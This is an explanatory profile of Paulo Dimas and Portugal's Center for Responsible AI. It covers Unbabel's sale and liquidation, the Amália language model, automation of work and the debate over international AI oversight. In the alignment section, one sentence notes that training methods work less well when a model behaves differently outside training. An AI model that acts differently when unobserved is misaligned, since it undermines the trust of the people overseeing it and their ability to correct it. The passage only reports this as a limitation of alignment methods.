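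Pedro traced the decision to sell to Web Summit in 2024, where he had said that translation might no longer need people within two or three years. He concluded that Unbabel was too small to reach customers before its rivals did. He called the sale a success, but ECO News' *Sale of Unbabel for “relatively low value” resulted in “total loss” for many investors* (2025) cited people close to the deal who said that turnover had halved and some investors had lost everything. One investor, the Madrid fund Buenavista Equity Partners, sued for €12.75 million in December 2025, according to ECO News' *Unbabel investor challenges sale of start-up to TransPerfect* (2026).

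A court declared the Portuguese company insolvent on 10 March 2026, and its creditors voted on 2 July to liquidate it. By then it had no employees and owed about €15.5 million, as Lusa's *Unbabel creditors approve closure, liquidation* (2026) reported. Customers had been leaving for cheaper generative AI, and Pedro told the court that he had been "defeated by Artificial Intelligence".

### Replacing the consortium's leader

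The sale came ten months before the Center's grant was due to end, and the work was well behind schedule. According to Essential Business' *Investment agency probes Unbabel over €13.3 million funding*, official information for the second quarter of 2025 showed that the consortium had completed only two of its 21 projects. Unbabel's four projects were still under way.

The Center asked IAPMEI, the agency overseeing the grant, to approve a new leader. ECO News understood in October 2025 that the proposed replacement was Sword Health. INESC-ID (2026) listed Sword Health as leader on a project sheet in February 2026, so the change probably took effect between those months. Sword Health was a natural choice because it was the second-largest recipient of the grant.

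After the insolvency, IAPMEI checked whether Unbabel had finished its projects. Essential Business noted that the company would have to return its share of the grant if it had not. By July, Lusa, citing the business newspaper *Jornal de Negócios*, had reported that Unbabel had met all its commitments but had spent less than its contract allowed, and owed back about €1.3 million. It is unclear from these accounts who finished the four projects once most of the staff had gone.

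The state may not recover the €1.3 million. IAPMEI is listed as a preferential creditor, but Wuessen, a Luxembourg financial company with a pledge over one of Unbabel's bank accounts, disputes the claim.

### Unbabel Labs, Halo and Dimas's departure

Unbabel Labs could not continue within a company that had no employees. Pedro had said that most of the product and research staff would move to TransPerfect, so some of the Labs team probably went there, but there is no account of where that team specifically went.

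Unbabel was already spinning off Halo, the device that lets people with ALS choose replies by tensing a muscle. Farinha's slides of February 2025 call it "An Unbabel spin-off", meaning a separate company formed around a project. Unbabel also advertised for a chief executive for Halo in *CEO*, a job listing that has since closed. TransPerfect's announcement (2025) names two products, the translation model TowerLLM and COMET, a tool for scoring translations, but does not mention Halo. Halo was therefore most likely not part of the sale. It is unclear who owns it now, or whether anyone took the job. Ownership matters to patients because they depend on someone to maintain the app and have given it recordings of their voices and details of their private lives.

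Dimas left Unbabel between August 2025 and May 2026. His profile on The Org still listed him as vice-president of product innovation around the time of the sale. CMU Portugal (2026), announcing a talk on 13 May, wrote that he "previously served" in that post. A speaker page for Encontro Ciência, a Portuguese science meeting, still gives his Unbabel title, but it also describes the consortium as led by Unbabel, so the organisers probably reused an old biography. He most likely left at the time of the sale or soon after, since no source places him at TransPerfect.

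### The Center after the grant

Dimas kept his job because it did not depend on Unbabel. According to Lusa's *AI consortium has 18 products, expects to bill €39M in 2027* (2026), he is chief executive of the Center for Responsible AI, a non-profit association, and spokesperson for the consortium of the same name. The consortium formed to carry out the grant, but the association can continue without it.

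How the association will be funded is less clear. Dimas told Lusa that members had made 87% of the planned investment by the end of March and that he expected the figure to pass 90%. More than €20 million of the €66 million invested by then was private money. But this money was for building products, and he named no source of funds for the association's future work. In another article from the interview, Lusa's *State calls for tender not aimed at startups* (2026), he described the Center as finishing its "first cycle", which suggests that he hopes for a second.

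The grant has ended and the start-ups need customers, but Dimas complained that the Portuguese state is a difficult one. He said that most public calls for tender, particularly in health, suit large consultancies, and called this "a curse that haunts us". A tender that requires a long record of similar contracts, for example, would exclude a young company however good its product was. Dimas has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but his consortium had also spent three and a half years trying to get products into hospitals.

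He also wants graduates to stay in Portugal. He said they leave because the country offers lower pay, too few stimulating problems and less advanced knowledge than they can find elsewhere. He proposes that start-ups sell products abroad and use the income to pay higher salaries.

### Amália and national sovereignty

Dimas's fullest public argument since the sale concerns Amália, an open large language model for European Portuguese. NOVA University Lisbon's science and technology faculty led the project, as NOVA FCT's *AMALIA* (2026) states. The team launched the model on 1 July 2026 with the prime minister present. Dimas insisted that the Center did not develop it. In Lusa's *Sovereign LLM 'Amália' débuts Wednesday* (2026), he described himself as "the person who brings partners together". He and the Center had organised a workshop on language technologies where researchers and officials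 began to agree that Portugal needed its own model.

Dimas believes Amália gives Portugal control over its language, culture and data. The argument about language is the most practical. Start-ups had approached the Center about using Amália because their customers wanted text that did not drift into Brazilian Portuguese.

Dimas would rather keep citizens' data on Portuguese infrastructure than send it to American cloud companies. This is a weaker argument for Amália than it sounds, because where the data goes depends on where a model runs, and a public agency could run any suitable open model on its own servers. Amália helps only if it does the job better than the alternatives, or if the state trusts it more because its makers have published how they built it.

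Dimas said that Portugal has its "own morality" and that Amália should help people share accurate information, such as the benefits of vaccines. The example does not fit the claim very well, because the benefits of vaccines are the same in every country. A better example would be a question on which Portuguese and American laws or customs differ. Even then, someone would have to decide which Portuguese views the model should reflect.

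Dimas made his case for sovereignty less than a year after Unbabel, the consortium's former leader, sold its language models and platform to an American buyer. The sale is an awkward background to his argument, but there is no evidence that he had any say in it.

Dimas made modest claims for Amália. He called it relatively small at 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and a version with 22 billion is planned. In Lusa's *Amália LLM available for anyone working in AI* (2026), he repeated that it is not another ChatGPT. Developers can extend it, copy the method behind it or reuse its training data, while ordinary citizens will use it indirectly, for example through the assistant on the government's website. He acknowledged that it has "many detractors".

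### Repetitive work and law graduates

The headline of an undated Business IT interview with Dimas translates as "We are introducing machines to replace repetitive cognitive work". This fairly describes several of the Center's products. Priberam's tool, for example, takes over much of the coding of clinical records.

Automation is more worrying for people whose whole job is repetitive, or who learn their profession by doing the repetitive work first. In his March 2026 lecture, Dimas discussed law graduates, who often spend their first years checking contracts and searching for earlier judgments. A firm that gives this work to a machine saves money immediately but may later lack experienced lawyers. The Center also has an interest in this area through NeuralShift's legal software.

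Dimas appeared on a podcast in February 2026 with Magda Cocco, a partner at VdA, the consortium's law firm. According to VdA's summary, *The greatest risk we face with artificial intelligence* (2026), Cocco expected society to adapt, as it has before, but worried about people losing the habit of critical thinking. The summary does not include Dimas's remarks.

Unbabel, which was itself automating translation, lost customers to cheaper and more general AI. Its history suggests that routine workers are not the only ones at risk.

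### Alignment and the limits of AI

In the same March lecture, Dimas discussed alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. He described it as combining human feedback after pre-training with written rules on fairness, privacy and legality.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This makes it fluent, but it will continue a racist rant as readily as a recipe. Developers then ask people to compare the model's answers and train it to give the kind those people prefer. Written rules help when a rater's quick judgement is wrong. For example, a rater might like a friendly, detailed reply that reveals somebody's medical history, but under a privacy rule, the developers would mark it down.

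These methods work best when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. They work less well when the answer is too hard to check, or when a model behaves differently outside training. They also don't settle who gives the feedback and who writes the rules, which is the practical side of Dimas's point about Portugal's "own morality". Slides for a general lecture have to simplify, so these show what he taught but not necessarily everything he thinks.

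He also used the lecture to show how uneven AI's abilities are, starting with a multiplication that a model got wrong in 2023 and then discussing later reasoning models. Long multiplication was hard for older models because they wrote the answer from left to right, while the first digits depend on carrying from the right. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before answering. The comparison is useful for students because it shows that a fluent model can fail at a simple task and that the failure may be temporary.

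### International oversight and regulation

In October 2026 Dimas said that creating an international body to supervise AI would be "very difficult", mainly because the United States, China and Europe approach the subject so differently. He also asked for more pragmatic rules that can keep up with the technology, according to Jornal de Negócios' *Criar um organismo internacional para supervisionar a IA será "muito difícil"* (2026).

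Others in Portugal were asking for much more. A month earlier Maria do Céu Patrão, who chairs the National Ethics Council for the Life Sciences, had called for "world governance" of AI. She argued that the technology is advancing faster than societies can control and regulate it, according to O Mirante's *Conselho Nacional de Ética quer regras globais para travar riscos* (2026). In November António Guterres, the Portuguese secretary-general of the United Nations, asked member states to create a multilateral framework to manage AI's risks by the end of 2027, according to Observador's *Guterres quer mecanismo para limitar riscos da IA já no próximo ano* (2026).

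Dimas and Patrão could both be right, since Dimas was talking about whether such a body is likely and Patrão about whether the world needs one. Events that September supported Dimas's doubts. Executive Digest's *22 países querem inteligência artificial 'sob controlo humano'* (2026) reported that 22 countries backed common standards, human control of AI and sharing information about serious safety incidents, but that the United States and China stayed out. Even without the two largest AI powers, a smaller group can share accident reports and agree on common tests, though it cannot supervise a laboratory in California or Beijing.

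OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working on a body to oversee AI risks, according to RTP's *OpenAI, Anthropic e DeepMind querem criar entidade para controlar riscos da IA* (2026). The plan does not require governments to agree, but it would leave the companies with a large say in their own supervision.

It is unclear what Dimas means by pragmatic rules, though the regulatory sandbox that BridgeAI recommended might be one example. Cocco, who advises companies on the EU AI Act, called the law extremely complex but not prohibitive and wanted governments to make it simpler. Patrão was more suspicious of complaints about regulation. She warned in Observador's *Conselho Nacional de Ética pede "governança mundial" para a Inteligência Artificial* (2026) that people with a direct financial interest in AI will say Europe has too much regulation. She was not talking about Dimas, but he speaks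 for companies that have to obey these rules. He deserves some benefit of the doubt, because he asked for rules that work better and, in the published summary, did not ask for fewer.

Dimas has made no known public statement about catastrophic risk from AI, whether from people losing control of advanced systems or using them to kill on a large scale. The closest he has come is to doubt that governments could agree on an international supervisor for AI.
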